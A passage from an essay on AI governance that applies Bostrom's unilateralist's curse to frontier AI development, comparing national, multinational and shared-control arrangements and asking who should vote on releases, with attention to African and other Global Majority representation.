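| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Having more developers raises the chance that one of them takes a harmful step, but less so if they think alike. That chance might therefore be lower with twenty developers in one city than with twenty spread around the world. However, developers who think alike also make the same mistakes, and none of them will notice.

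The value of p can also change as developers are added. It would rise if competition made them careless, and it might fall if a newcomer set a good example, as the blueprint's partnership is meant to do. Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance of taking a harmful step, and a third joins with a chance of only 1%. The total risk rises from 9.8% to 10.7%, so even a careful newcomer adds some risk. But if its example lowered the others' chances from 5% to 4.5%, the total would be slightly lower than before it joined.

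Developers who understand the curse can correct for it. A developer that alone wants to take a step should ask why the others have held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate, for one set of assumptions, that each member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse does not automatically affect all decision-makers. However, a company that expects a rival to act soon anyway has less reason to be cautious.

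The best-known objection is that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually helps. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of deferring to the group. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. But they reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. For AI, governments can protect employees who reveal a danger while limiting who may release a dangerous model.

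### Three ways to organise development

If many countries each had their own frontier developer, each of their governments could inspect it, take it to court, question its staff and tax its profits. But no government could stop a developer in another country, and more developers would be able to take a harmful step. If ten developers judged independently and each had a 5% chance of taking that step, the chance that at least one would take it would be about 40%. National laws would not solve this, because the most permissive government would decide for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws can move this "unilateralist's curse" from individuals to nations.

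A multinational developer would add only one developer to the existing group. Several governments would oversee it, so the project would be less likely to adopt one government's mistake. But the blueprint calls for the project's leaders to act quickly and with considerable independence, which would limit how closely the members could supervise them. As with an international monopoly, a member could also leave and take its researchers home. The partnership would not reduce the number of developers unless the United States and China gave up their own programmes, and countries outside it would still have no say.

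The third option is to leave development where it is and share control over the most important decisions. For example, an international panel could vote on whether a company may release a model that fails a safety test. This wouldn't add any developers, and independent reviewers could catch each other's mistakes. If five reviewers each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful release, and their errors are independent, a majority will approve it only about 0.1% of the time. If they all rely on the developer's own account, they may share its mistakes, and the chance could be as high as 5%. The panel would therefore need reviewers with frontier expertise who had tested the model themselves. This is a reason to spread expertise in evaluating models even if development stays concentrated.

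Giving every member a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member would decide. If twenty states each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe and useful model, at least one would block it 64% of the time.

The hardest part would be getting the host states to agree. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, studied earlier international institutions and found that negotiations over new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake, or much more expertise, than the rest. Negotiations also take longer with more members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while 125 parties in a round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. A central body can also give lobbyists a single target. Leicht sees no way an American government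 would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Other states have some leverage through their markets and the chip supply chain, but probably not enough to force the United States to accept a binding vote.

A weaker arrangement might be achievable, in which foreign evaluators test models before release and get early warning of accidents but cannot block anything. A group of countries could ask developers for the access that Britain's institute already has and share the results with states that have no institute.

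### Who should have a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues ask whether a vote on taking a step should include only those able to take it or everyone it would affect. Limiting the vote to those able to act makes it easier to organise, but leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, and so favours those who wanted it. A vote on AI limited to frontier developers or their governments would have the same bias, and billions of people would have no say in decisions that might harm them.

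A partnership of middle powers would only partly correct this. One of the blueprint's authors was the Indian government's chief scientific adviser and another works in South Korea, but none lists an African or Latin American institution. Such a group could overlook environmental damage, which Okolo and Raji note is one of the four main kinds of risk in the African Union's AI strategy. The category includes electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, and the strategy emphasises it because mining and oil companies have already polluted parts of the continent.

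Okolo and Raji, who both work in the United States, want Global Majority countries to help write international rules from the start. They propose rotating leadership, regional working groups with the power to make decisions, and centres of expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, where officials could learn to assess AI without moving abroad. African governments have begun to organise. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI, alongside a proposed $60 billion fund for infrastructure and new companies.

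Fairer representation would not necessarily make AI development more cautious. Many governments of states without a frontier developer care at least as much about access to AI as about its dangers, and their companies benefit from free open-weight models. These governments might vote to publish a model that the host states would rather keep private. Anyone who wants them to have a vote because they share the risks has to accept that they may judge those risks differently.
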